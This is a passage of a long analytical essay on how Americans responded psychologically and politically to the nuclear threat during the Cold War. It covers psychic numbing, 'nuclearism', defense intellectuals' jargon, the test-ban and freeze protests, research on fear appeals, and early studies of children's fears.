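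The multiplication is correct, but the result may overstate what people believed. Fiske combined answers to separate questions, and people who said that a war was quite possible may never have worked out what that implied for themselves. The average could also be one-third even if many answers were near zero, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". In a 1983 Gallup poll, roughly half of Americans called nuclear war within the next ten years fairly or very unlikely.

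A one-third chance spread evenly over forty years comes to about 1 percent a year. That is roughly the yearly risk of death from all causes for an American in their late fifties, and most people that age don't think about dying every day. A cancer diagnosis tends to concentrate the risk in a few years and forces the patient to decide about treatment at once. So people's calm is less strange than the cancer comparison suggests, though it's still somewhat strange, because a 1 percent yearly chance of losing one's family, city and country along with one's life is much worse than the ordinary risk of death in one's late fifties.

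Fiske's review also reports a result that seems to support Lifton. When telephone interviewers asked people to describe a nuclear war, they gave about twice as much abstract content as concrete content, and talked more about material damage than human suffering. "Nobody left" was a typical phrase. Hiroshima's survivors talked almost entirely about people. Numbed people might well picture the rubble and leave out the burned bodies. But people who had never seen a bombed city would probably talk in generalities even if they weren't numbed, especially to a stranger on the telephone.

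### Three explanations for the calm

If numbing explains people's calm, the calm is a defense against a feeling that would otherwise be hard to bear. We would then expect calm people to avoid reminders of nuclear war more than they avoid other unpleasant subjects. We would also expect the people who feel most helpless to be the most numb, since closing-off protected survivors from helplessness, among other things.

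Another possibility is that people reasonably ignore what they cannot change. If so, we would expect them to treat nuclear war much like other political issues, on which most people do little except vote. In a later article, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske argued that many reactions fit the usual findings about citizens and politics. Fuld and Nevin (1988) reached a similar view through decision theory in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?* They traced inaction to the sense that one person's efforts make no difference, and inferred that teaching people about the danger would achieve little unless they also came to feel they had some influence over it.

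The belief that protest is useless explains well why people didn't act, but less well why they didn't worry. People worry all the time about things they can't change, such as a parent's illness or the result of a medical test. Something else must have kept nuclear war out of most people's thoughts. It could have been numbing, but it could also have been that nuclear war was abstract, had been possible for decades without happening, and was less pressing than other concerns.

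The gap may also have looked larger to psychologists than it was. Fiske suspected that worried researchers saw their own worry in everyone else because of false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's attitudes. She warned colleagues at a symposium on nuclear war that their personal and professional involvement put them at risk of it.

There is some historical support for this. After 1945 psychologists set out to soothe the public's fears of the bomb, but their efforts tapered off when the public turned out to be less worried than they had expected. In the 1980s some therapists reported deep nuclear fear in their patients, but people who seek out a therapist known as a peace activist are not a fair sample of the public. Still, false consensus can explain only why the calm surprised researchers, not why people were calm. The bias could also lead an unworried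 researcher to assume that nobody else is worried, so it is a reason to distrust everyone's intuitions, including the skeptics'.

### What would tell them apart

In *The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of a fairly well-educated group of Americans, distress tended to be higher among people who thought war more probable and among those who believed that citizens could do something to prevent it. The second result fits two explanations, so it doesn't help us choose between them. People who feel helpless may report less distress because they ignore dangers they cannot affect, or because they close off emotionally, as Lifton's theory would suggest.

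A University of Connecticut project, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, comes closer to separating numbing from powerlessness. It found that denial and a sense of power over political events each had a direct effect on people's intentions to act. If that is right, feeling powerless does not fully explain inaction. But denial is not the same as numbing, and people often fail to do what they intend. The project also found that arousing fear made women more active and men less so, which none of the explanations predicts.

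Researchers could test for numbing better by letting people who report little worry choose what to read. If they skipped articles about nuclear war more often than articles about an equally grim danger they were just as unable to prevent, that would be evidence of a special defense. If they treated both alike, ordinary inattention would be enough to explain their calm. False consensus is easier to test. Psychologists could write down how worried they are, and how worried they think the public is, before seeing a representative survey.

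Long conversations with ordinary people would help most. Surveys in the 1980s used representative samples but asked fairly shallow questions, while clinicians interviewed people in more depth but did not have representative samples. Fiske thought the essential research needed both depth and a representative sample, and that it apparently had not been done. Lifton had come close in Hiroshima, where he chose half of his interviewees at random and talked to each survivor at length.

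### Could anything refute the theory?

If calm people are numb and upset people are emerging from numbness, then no reaction could count against the theory. Lifton's descriptions don't resolve this problem. He described numbing as a reduced capacity to feel, which implies that even a vivid reminder of nuclear war should produce a weak response. But he also said that the fear was merely suppressed and could return, which implies that the right reminder should produce a strong one. Each claim could be tested separately, but someone who accepts both can explain any result afterward.

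Films about nuclear war made some viewers more worried for a few weeks. This is some evidence that people had not lost the capacity to feel. They may have been suppressing their fear, but the finding fits equally well with Fiske's simpler explanation that people feel more strongly about whatever is on their minds.

The theory also has the timing problem that Boyer pointed out, since a permanent instinct to shy away from mass death cannot explain why public attention rose and fell. Lifton could answer that the instinct is constant but the forces acting on it vary, since in his view authorities encourage numbing and protest movements help people break out of it. That is possible, but then whatever makes the movements rise and fall would explain most of the change in public attention.

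His best reply to the surveys is that nuclear complacency "is never as great as it may appear". He told Carroll that the image of nuclear holocaust never leaves people, even when they talk little about it, and that they can quickly recover their sense of the danger. Something like this happened in the early 1980s, after many quiet years. Kubo's observation strengthens the reply. A pollster who asked Hiroshima's survivors about bomb tests in 1962 might have recorded only mild concern from people who were terrified of falling ill. Low reported worry is therefore not enough to refute the theory.

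But Americans' apparent calm is not evidence for the theory either. In Hiroshima, Lifton knew what his subjects had been through, and he spent hours finding out what they felt beneath their composure. Nobody had done the same with a representative sample of Americans, and some of them may have been as calm as they seemed.

Lifton also believed that people ought to have been more afraid. He distinguished fear, which can be an appropriate response to a real danger, from anxiety, and thought that too little fear made nuclear war more likely. He may have been right about that. But people can fear a danger too little because they think it improbable or have other things to worry about, without being numb to it.

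## Nuclearism, or faith in the weapons as a source of safety

Some people responded to nuclear weapons with attachment instead of dread. Lifton called this nuclearism, an emotional dependence on the weapons for safety, power or even salvation. He developed the idea in *The Broken Connection* (1979) and *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), which he wrote with Richard Falk, a law professor at Princeton. Such dependence is hard to distinguish from the ordinary opinion that nuclear weapons prevent war, because either would lead a person to support keeping them.

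### From awe to reliance

Lifton thought people cope with mortality partly through a sense that something of them will live on in their children, their work or their community. A weapon that could end all human life threatens that comfort too. In *The Broken Connection*, he argued that some people respond by embracing the weapon, and he compared this to a religion with the bomb as its god.

Nuclearism begins, roughly, when a person sees or imagines the weapon and feels awe or terror. The terror brings a sense of contact with an ultimate power, of the kind believers attribute to God. Nothing else then seems strong enough to protect anybody, so the person comes to rely on the weapon. In a talk reported in Olanoff's *Lifton condemns nuclear weapons; gives theory of atrocity*, Lifton said that the weapons' apocalyptic character "causes us to see them as God's work", and defined nuclearism as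 worship of them.

*Indefensible Weapons* uses the word more broadly. Connery's (1983) review summarizes the book's idea of nuclearism as entrusting our security to nuclear weapons, which would include nearly everyone who favored deterrence. Lifton traced this trust to a helplessness that people refuse to face. In his half of the book, which is about politics, Falk argued that American governments had always tried to stay ahead in nuclear arms, had kept the public out of the decision and had exaggerated the Soviet threat to justify it. Connery, a Jesuit who shared the goal of disarmament, thought the book grossly underestimated that threat. His complaint also matters for the psychology, because arming against a real enemy may not need a special emotional explanation.

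### Laurence and Teller

William Laurence, a science reporter for the New York Times, fits Lifton's sequence best. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, recruited him to chronicle it. Laurence was the only journalist at the first atomic test in July 1945. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* quotes his description of the explosion as "fascinating and terrifying, uplifting and crushing". He felt as though he were present when God said "Let there be light."

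At first, awe did not make him trust the bomb. After another test in 1946, he warned in the Times that without some means of control it would "inevitably lead to the destruction of civilization." He changed his mind ten years later, according to Undark's *‘Atomic Bill’ and the Birth of the Bomb* (2017). From a ship in the Pacific, he watched a hydrogen bomb explode about 40 miles away, about four miles off target, with hundreds of times the power of the 1945 test. He thought about what it would do to New York or Moscow, and felt he was having a nightmare in broad daylight. Then a "more reassuring thought" took over. The cloud was "a protective umbrella that will forever shield mankind", because no aggressor could now start a war without being annihilated.

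This is very close to what Lifton described, though Laurence's account comes from a book published three years later, and he was prone to exaggeration. He also gave a reason for feeling safe, the usual argument for deterrence. But his reasons changed over time. Two months after the test, he wrote that a design with less fallout had "humanized" the hydrogen bomb, and that this made it a better deterrent because people would object less to its use. In the book, he wrote that the bomb kept the peace because it meant annihilation. Someone could hold both views, but Laurence seems to have found almost any development in the weapons reassuring. He also hoped that atomic energy would make the earth "a paradise of plenty", much as some people now hope of advanced AI.

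The Atomic Energy Commission asked the FBI more than once to investigate whether his articles gave away secrets, so he was not simply repeating the official line. Undark concludes that he dulled his dread by fooling himself.

Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the hydrogen bomb, is a worse fit, because his commitment began with fear of an enemy rather than awe of the weapon. In May 1940 he heard President Roosevelt tell a meeting of scientists that freedom would be lost unless they made weapons to defend it. Teller felt that the president was speaking to him personally. Invention & Technology's *What Edward Teller Did* quotes him as saying later, "My mind was made up, and it has not changed since." At the time of the speech, German tanks were overrunning the Low Countries and nobody had yet seen a nuclear explosion.

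His later arguments were often practical. Galison and Bernstein's *In any light* quotes his October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi, in which he wrote that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". He added that international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the danger.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nature of Nuclear Warfare* (1957), Teller wrote that the real distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was "between an effective weapon and an outmoded weapon". He wanted underground shelters that each held at least a thousand people, within fifteen minutes' walk of everyone in crowded areas. He also wanted the country to store trucks, gasoline, machine tools and two years' food. He thought that with the shelters, casualties need not be much greater than in past wars. If the country prepared so well that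 an attack could hurt but not destroy it, he wrote, "such an attack, I believe, will never come."

Lifton and colleagues discuss Teller as an example of nuclearism, and Lifton says Teller concluded from Hiroshima that the country should never stop making deadlier weapons. This criticism has some merit, because Teller's hope of keeping losses down to the level of past wars depended on a vast shelter system that did not exist. But he stated the conditions for his confidence and admitted he wasn't sure the industrial stockpiles were feasible. He also wrote that preparedness alone would not prevent war in the long run, and that the world would need international law.

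Teller (1999), in *Hiroshima*, even regrets not supporting a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had talked him out of supporting it. Teller was past ninety when he wrote this and had a reputation to defend, so his memories may be unreliable. The 1957 article is better evidence, and it reads more like an overconfident plan than worship of the weapons.

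### A year among defense analysts

Most people who worked on nuclear strategy never saw a bomb explode. They could grow comfortable with the weapons just by learning to talk about them, as Carol Cohn did and described in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987). Cohn, a college teacher, attended a two-week summer workshop on nuclear weapons in 1984, then stayed for a year at the host university's center on defense technology and arms control. There she attended lectures, interviewed students and talked with the civilian experts who devised nuclear strategy. She found many of them charming and decent, and couldn't understand how they could do this work.

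The experts called an attack on cities a "countervalue attack" and civilian deaths "collateral damage". A "surgically clean" strike targeted weapons or command centers, though government estimates of the deaths it would cause ranged from 2 million to 50 million. Other terms sounded homey. Warheads were "RVs" (reentry vehicles), and submarine crews called the missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm". On one tour, an officer asked visitors if they wanted to "pat the missile". Strategists called their own community "the nuclear priesthood", which fits Lifton's comparison with religion, although they may have been half joking.

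Cohn enjoyed the language, and the more she used it, the "less frightened" she was of nuclear war. She says this was because the words were abstract, mastering them felt like mastering the weapons, and they described a nuclear war from the point of view of the people launching it. She could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of anyone they would burn. When she asked questions in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant. In their language, the closest she could come to "peace" was "strategic stability", which meant a balance of weapons.

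A calculation about missiles shows how analysts left the victims out of their reasoning. They assumed that it took two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. If one side fires them all, it destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none left, while the other side still has 500. A magazine writer whom Cohn quotes concluded that "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." If each missile instead carries ten warheads, the side that fires first can destroy all 1,000 enemy missiles with 200 of its own and have 800 left.

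Cohn points out that in the single-warhead case a thousand nuclear bombs have gone off in the victim's country, while the attacker's is untouched. The victim is better off only if one counts nothing but missiles. Her criticism of the wording is fair, but the calculation was still useful. A government that expects to lose all its missiles if it waits may fire them in a panic, so both sides had good reason to get rid of multiple warheads. An analyst could work this out without picturing any casualties, and the conclusion might still save lives.

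Lifton proposed that the strategists stayed calm by forming a "nuclear weapons self", a partly separate self that did the work and protected them from guilt. He took the idea from his research on Nazi doctors, though he stressed that he was not equating the two groups. Cohn's experience suggests that people can become this calm without forming a separate self. Within a few weeks she had stopped noticing what had shocked her, and new vocabulary, likable company and the pleasure of being an insider seem enough to explain this.

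Cohn was a single observer and did not measure anyone's fear. But Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, describes much the same change in herself. She read Cohn's article as a student, became a nuclear scholar and later caught herself getting impatient with newcomers who recoiled from the jargon. She also thinks that some emotional distance is probably necessary for the work, and that most people in the field want to prevent nuclear war. Larkin thinks it is still unclear whether sanitized language makes leaders more willing to use the weapons.

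Cohn became less afraid because she had learned a vocabulary, so her reduced fear was a poor guide to the danger. Her original terror may also have been a poor guide.

### Is trust in deterrence a syndrome?

A defender of deterrence could accept everything Cohn reports and still think that nuclear weapons prevent war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that they do so by making it obvious how destructive a major war would be. A government facing nuclear retaliation can't hope for a quick victory, as governments could in 1914, and its leaders needn't be especially wise to see this. In his 1986 essay "The Long Peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had gone four decades without fighting each other, despite many crises. He gave nuclear weapons part of the credit, along with the division of power between two large states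 and the satellites that let each watch the other.

Deterrence might work even if people believe in it because it soothes their fear of death. So when Himal Southasian's *Nuclearism, genocidal mentality and psychic numbing* describes nuclearism as a "psychopathological syndrome", that does not show the belief is false. Protesters' belief that protest helps could be explained in the same way.

Lifton greatly broadened the term "nuclearism" in his last years. In the interview with Lifton and colleagues, he calls deterrence thinking "a form of nuclearism" and the bombing of Hiroshima an act of it. That seems to cover both Oppenheimer and Teller. Yet by Teller's account, Oppenheimer wanted to use the bomb and then stop developing it, while Teller came to want to develop it and limit its use. Because the term covers such different positions, it explains little about either man.

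Lifton also harshly criticized people who openly weighed the risks. A group of Harvard scholars wrote in 1983 that "living with nuclear weapons is our only hope", but accepted that this carried some risk of nuclear war. Lifton called their study "intellectually and morally scandalous". The scholars may have been wrong, but admitting that a policy could fail is a sign of judgment, and Laurence made no such admission when he used the word "forever".

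The long peace is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks, at least on the risk of nuclear war. Both superpowers had the bomb for 42 years, from 1949 to 1991. If the risk had been 5 percent every year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been only about 12 percent, so the risk was probably lower. But the chance would have been about 66 percent with a yearly risk of 1 percent, and 96 percent with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. The outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether the yearly risk was 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

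Waltz and Gaddis have a stronger case about major wars of any kind. Europe's great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945, but no major war among themselves during the rest of the Cold War. The bomb is a plausible cause of that change. In 1988 the political scientist John Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War and general contentment with the postwar order would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Lifton suggested that peace movements and the memory of Hiroshima might explain why nobody had used the bomb again, but he conceded that the exact answer is unknown.

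### Telling faith from judgment

One way to tell faith from judgment is to see whether people's confidence changes after a near-accident. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert.

The safeguards had worked, as a believer in deterrence could point out, but the false alarm was also a reason to trust the system less. Suppose a reliable warning system has a false alarm like this once every 100 years on average and catches 999 in 1,000 of them, while an unreliable system has one every 10 years and catches nine in ten. In any given year, the unreliable system is then about nine times as likely to have a false alarm that is caught in time. Anyone who had thought the two kinds of system equally probable should now be about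 90 percent sure that this one is unreliable. These numbers are invented, but if unreliable systems have many more false alarms than reliable ones, a narrow escape should usually lower confidence in the system.

People who expected frequent false alarms and good checks are an exception, since they have learned nothing new. Researchers would therefore need to ask strategists in advance what they expect. Confidence that grew during quiet years and also after every narrow escape would be hard to call a judgment.

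Attachment to the weapons might also show in how many of them people want. If deterrence works because retaliation would be ruinous, extra weapons add little beyond some number. Waltz thought a fairly small force was enough, as long as it could survive an attack. Falk put the number at ten or so, which Connery found simplistic. At its peak, the American arsenal held about 30,000 weapons. Strategists had other reasons for wanting a large arsenal, such as destroying Soviet missiles before launch, but the argument that retaliation keeps the peace does not justify one that size.

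People who think nuclear weapons bring peace should be able to say whose weapons do. Waltz applied the idea consistently, arguing that the bomb would make new owners cautious too, so its gradual spread might be good. The experts Cohn met trusted American weapons much more than anyone else's. One lecturer compared countries that might acquire the bomb to children whose parents must set limits. That comparison is not a reason to trust one government's weapons more than another's, though there can be good reasons, such as better safeguards against unauthorized use.

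Some strategists may not have had much faith in their own theories. Cohn cites interviews by Steven Kull in which some of them seemed aware, at least part of the time, that their models did not match the real world. They justified using the models by saying that other people believed in them, but when Kull asked who, they could not name anyone. The excuse has some logic, because deterrence does depend on what other people believe. But it means that a nuclear policy could last for years even if hardly anyone involved believed the reasoning behind it.

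## Protests against fallout and for a nuclear freeze

Twice during the Cold War, large numbers of ordinary people protested to change nuclear policy. A campaign against fallout from nuclear tests ended in the test ban treaty of 1963. The campaign for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, drew bigger crowds in the early 1980s but failed to win a freeze. In late 1959, according to Boyer, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing, and about the same share later favored the freeze, so popularity can't explain the different outcomes.

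### Strontium in milk and teeth

The American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, code-named Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Much of the world first learned about fallout from news of the Japanese fishermen sickened by the test. Over the next few years, people learned that fallout was in their food. The body treats strontium-90 much like calcium, so when cows grazed on contaminated grass and children drank the milk, some of the strontium settled in the children's bones and teeth.

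In December 1958 a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. A tooth shows roughly how much strontium-90 a child took in around the time of birth, so the collection recorded contamination year by year. The first results, in 1961, showed levels rising in children born during the early 1950s. The survey eventually gathered about 320,000 teeth, and those of children born in 1963 contained about fifty times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in 1950. The amounts were still small, and scientists disagreed about how many cancers they would cause. But parents could worry about fallout without imagining a nuclear war, and the obvious remedy was to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

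The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, started in 1957 under Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker. It generally preferred advertisements with famous sponsors to marches. One showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning down at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." But in May 1960 SANE held a large rally at Madison Square Garden in New York, after which five thousand people marched to the United Nations. Women Strike for Peace, which began around Washington, D.C., in 1961, demonstrated more readily. Boyer credits it with demonstrations in sixty cities involving fifty thousand women.

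Boyer also notes that opposition to testing shrank when relations with the Soviet Union worsened and grew when they improved. If fear of nuclear war had driven the campaign, one would expect the reverse. Many people apparently wanted their own side to keep testing when war seemed close.

### The test ban and the quiet after it

In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones", a danger campaigners had warned about for years. Cousins helped run a citizens' campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

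It is hard to say how much of this the protesters caused. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, points out that officials rarely credit protest movements with changing their minds about national security, so memoirs and interviews are poor evidence. He suggests looking for policy changes that are difficult to explain without the protests. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, which fairly easily explains why they reached some sort of agreement in 1963. But the treaty banned only the tests that put strontium in milk, as one would expect if governments were responding to complaints about fallout.

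There was also a practical reason to leave underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect the other's open-air tests from a distance, but a ban on underground tests would have required inspections, and the two sides could not agree on how many. They also gave up little, since weapons designers could keep testing underground. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, conceded that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster".

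Strontium levels in American milk fell after 1963, although France and China kept testing bombs above ground for years. Parents who had protested only because they wanted clean milk had got what they wanted, and had no particular reason to continue.

The American organizations shrank fast. Only twenty-five delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. By July 1966 nuclear disarmament was the ninth item on the agenda of a SANE board meeting that was mostly about Vietnam, and in 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. Boyer thinks earlier quarrels had also weakened the movement. After a senator accused SANE of harboring communists in 1960, its leaders banned them, which drove away several directors and the student branch. The treaty can't fully explain the decline, because the marches abroad kept growing for a while. About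 200,000 people in thirteen countries joined the Easter marches of 1962, and by 1964 half a million people marched in twenty countries.

A dispute over missile defense later in the decade ended similarly. The army planned to station nuclear-armed antimissile rockets near several big cities, and people in the suburbs objected to living next to them. In 1969 President Nixon moved the first sites to remote missile fields. Meyer counts the 1972 treaty limiting such systems as a win for the campaign against them, but many suburban protesters had only wanted the rockets moved elsewhere.

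### A freeze that most people supported

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the freeze proposal, entered arms control as a typist at a research institute. There she learned that talks on a complete test ban had broken down because the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. She wondered why they hadn't settled on five. Her 1980 statement, "A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", made an equally simple proposal that both countries freeze their arsenals and then negotiate reductions. People could understand it without training in strategy, and neither government had to go first.

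The historian Lawrence Wittner, in Peace Magazine, partly attributes the revival of protest to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants in the late 1970s, so a nearby, physical danger may again have helped mobilize people. Meyer adds that movements tend to grow when experts who are losing an argument inside the government take it to the public. The Senate had never ratified SALT II, the treaty meant to follow SALT I, and the new Reagan administration distrusted arms control. People who would normally have lobbied officials therefore had good reason to try speaking at churches and town meetings instead.

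In June 1982, hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York. That fall, ten states held referendums on a freeze, and it lost only in Arizona. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202, then passed one on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149.

The House vote meant less than it seemed to. The resolution only advised the president, and an amendment allowed the freeze to lapse if arms reductions did not follow. About three weeks after passing the resolution, the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and dozens of members voted for both the freeze and the missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

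Many voters were also ambivalent. Overpeck reports that in 1982 as many as eight in ten people supported a freeze, while about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honor one. If both figures describe the same public, at least six in ten people held both views. People who want an agreement but don't trust the other side may be content with a president who buys more missiles while saying he is negotiating.

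Very few supporters acted on their opinion. Even if a million people marched in New York, as the organizers claimed, they made up less than half a percent of the US population.

### Did the protests change policy?

The timing of events supports the claim that protests helped move Reagan toward arms control. He took office in no hurry to negotiate. In November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, he offered to cancel new American medium-range missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Talks on long-range weapons opened that June, the month of the New York march. Meyer regards the change in Reagan's language as a small gain for the freeze movement that led to more concrete ones. In Peace Magazine, Wittner credits disarmament activists with saving the world from nuclear war, a stronger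 claim than the timing supports.

Skeptics answer that American strength made the Soviet Union come to an agreement. NATO's new missiles began arriving in Europe in late 1983 despite the protests. The 1987 treaty that removed them also removed the Soviet missiles they were meant to offset, and Moscow might not have given those up for nothing. Military spending kept rising, and in 1984 Reagan won forty-nine states against an opponent who supported the freeze. The agreements of the late 1980s also owed much to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

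The protests probably affected when the administration started talks, but had much less effect on what it built. They may have made more difference in Congress, which in 1985 limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted, but many members were worried about the cost and about where to put the missiles. Nobody knows whether there would have been a war without the protests.

The freeze also fits poorly with Graham's finding that opinions held by at least 60 percent of the public tended to influence arms control. It had more support than that but failed, though his study ended in 1980. Perhaps what most of its supporters wanted was serious negotiation, which they eventually got.

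### Activists and survivalists

Activists' views on nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's, according to Fiske, so opinions don't explain why some people acted and most did not. But activists thought about nuclear war often, on the order of several minutes a day, and they pictured it in detail, with people screaming and miles of rubble. They expected protest to work. They blamed governments for the danger but thought citizens had a duty to do something about it. They also tended to feel in control of their lives, and their friends and families approved of their activism.

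Survivalists thought war was fairly likely but expected to live through it. Reason's *Don't Plan to Die* (1982), a survivalist's account of reading the scientific literature, claims that an informed and prepared family could come very close to a "100 percent probability of long-term survival". That was much too optimistic for a family living near a target, but such optimism helps explain why survivalists reported little worry.

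More surprisingly, survivalists felt they had little control over their lives, and they attributed the danger of war to historical forces. Perhaps stocking a basement appeals to people who don't expect to influence wider events. Fiske had less data on survivalists than on activists, and partly inferred that survivalists often thought about nuclear war.

People may act because they believe action works, but acting may also lead them to believe it. Someone who has just marched with several hundred thousand others may well go home thinking that marches matter. Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti, who studied risk communication, observe in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) that people are more likely to read a campaign's leaflets after signing its petition than before. They suggest that people who have signed, perhaps only out of politeness, then look for reasons to have done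 so. Surveys taken at a single time can't separate the effect of belief on action from the effect of action on belief.

### Does it help to frighten people?

Sandman and Valenti wrote their article to persuade fellow activists to stop terrifying audiences. A standard antinuclear speech, which the pediatrician Helen Caldicott had made famous, described what a nuclear warhead would do to the audience's town. Insiders called these speeches "bombing runs". One evening somebody interrupted one to ask, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

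Sandman and Valenti thought the speeches energized people who were already committed and made everyone else more numb. They recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and offering people something easy to do first. In their view, the freeze attracted millions in 1982 because it offered believable hope, but by 1985 many of those people could no longer believe in it. To support the appeal to love, they cited a 1960s experiment about community fallout shelters, in which threats to people's families were more persuasive than threats to themselves. The campaigners who talked about children's milk seem to have understood this.

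Psychologists had been studying fear appeals, messages that try to change behavior by describing a danger, since the early 1950s. One of their main ideas is protection motivation theory. In the version that UNC School of Medicine's *protection motivation theory* describes, three beliefs multiply together:

motivation to protect oneself = how bad the harm would be × how likely it is × how well the recommended step works

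Suppose a listener rates each belief from 0 to 1. If they think nuclear war would be as bad as possible (1), that it has a one-third chance of happening, and that protest could do a fair amount to prevent it (0.5), multiplying the three gives a motivation of about 0.17. If they think protest is useless, the last number is 0, and if the multiplication holds, a more frightening speech would not raise their motivation above 0.

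The theory did fairly well in the laboratory. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983), 153 student smokers read made-up essays about smoking and health. The students were more inclined to quit when the essays described illness as likely, and when they described quitting as an effective way to avoid it. The results also supported adding a fourth belief to the theory, that one can take the protective step.

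The most comprehensive test came much later. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totaling about 27,000 people, to measure how frightening messages affect attitudes, intentions and behavior. The average effect was modest, with a d of 0.29 (d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group). This means that a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its recommendations than about 61 percent of those who saw a milder message or none. The effect was 0.43 when the message said that the recommended step would work or that people could manage it, and 0.21 when it said neither.

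These results count against the strongest warnings about scaring people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired. Very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison. Messages also worked better on audiences with more women, which fits the experiment in *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, where fear made women more active and men less so. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that strong fear can make people avoid or resist a message, but an audience can be defensive overall and still move slightly in the direction the speaker wants.

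Sandman and Valenti argued that such experiments mostly used calm volunteers and mild subjects, such as brushing one's teeth, and so revealed little about people whom the threat of nuclear war had terrified into numbness. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* weakens the first half of this argument. It compared 80 sets of results from experiments with 19 from real events, such as wars and hurricanes, and found that people rated their fear about as high in response to the messages as to the events. But people may give the same rating to quite different feelings, and nobody has shown that numb members of an audience, if there are any, respond like the students in these experiments.

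The kind of reassurance people get also matters. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) distinguished between telling people that a step works and telling them that they are able to take it. Messages saying that the step works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not address whether it works. Telling people that they could take the step made no clear difference. The two reviews are not independent, because they share many studies. Still, this result fits the freeze rather well, since anyone could sign a petition and the doubt was about whether it would do any good.

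Applying any of this to nuclear weapons is still a stretch. About 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed concerned health. For environmental and social issues the average effect was only 0.06, from eleven comparisons, although Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between topics. A smaller effect for such issues would make sense, because a petition works only if many other people sign and a government then gives way, whereas a tetanus shot protects the person who gets it whatever anyone else does. The freeze organizers therefore could not honestly promise that their petition would work, as doctors can with the shot.

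## Studies of children's fear of nuclear war

Some psychologists and psychiatrists suspected that growing up under the threat of nuclear war harmed children's minds even if the war never came. They published most of their studies in the early 1960s and the 1980s, when adults were also most alarmed. Many children clearly did worry about nuclear war, but estimates of the share depend heavily on how the question was worded, and the evidence of lasting harm is weak.

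### The first questionnaires

In 1962 a group of colleagues in New York who called themselves the Committee on Children wanted to know whether children would bring up nuclear war on their own, so their questionnaires avoided the subject. One item began, "Think about the world as it may be about 10 years from now." Others asked how the children would like the world to be different and what they would ask for with three wishes. In *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*, Escalona (1964), a psychologist in the group, reported on the answers of 311 children between 10 and 17.

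The children wrote about robots, flying cars and trips to the moon, and nearly all wished for a long life and lots of money. But 218 of them, or 70 percent, also mentioned war or peace. One 12-year-old described moon travel and new kinds of transportation, then added, "Maybe we will not even be here 10 years from now."

Escalona warned that these were pilot studies and supported no general conclusions, even about New York. Her group tried four versions of the questionnaire and collected some of the answers in October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. The results varied greatly by social class. Every upper-middle-class child mentioned war, compared with 39 percent of the poorest children, a figure that excludes a small and very pessimistic group from Harlem. Escalona thought that gangs, jobs and school grades left poor children less "room" for remote dangers.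 The poor children who did mention war were at least as gloomy about it as other children.

Escalona's theory went much further than her data. She believed that the nuclear threat had a "corrosive and malignant influence" on the development of all children. She reasoned that children learn how to be adults from the adults around them, and that on this subject they mostly saw evasion or helplessness. She also thought that teenagers put up with the troubles of growing up because they expect adulthood to be worth it, and that they lose this reason if they think the world is doomed. This is plausible, but a questionnaire that children fill in once can't show how they develop, and Escalona herself called the idea a hypothesis.

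The psychologist Milton Schwebel asked students more directly whether they expected a war, during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and again during the Cuban crisis a year later. Many said they did. Because he asked during crises, their answers are weak evidence of what children feel at other times.

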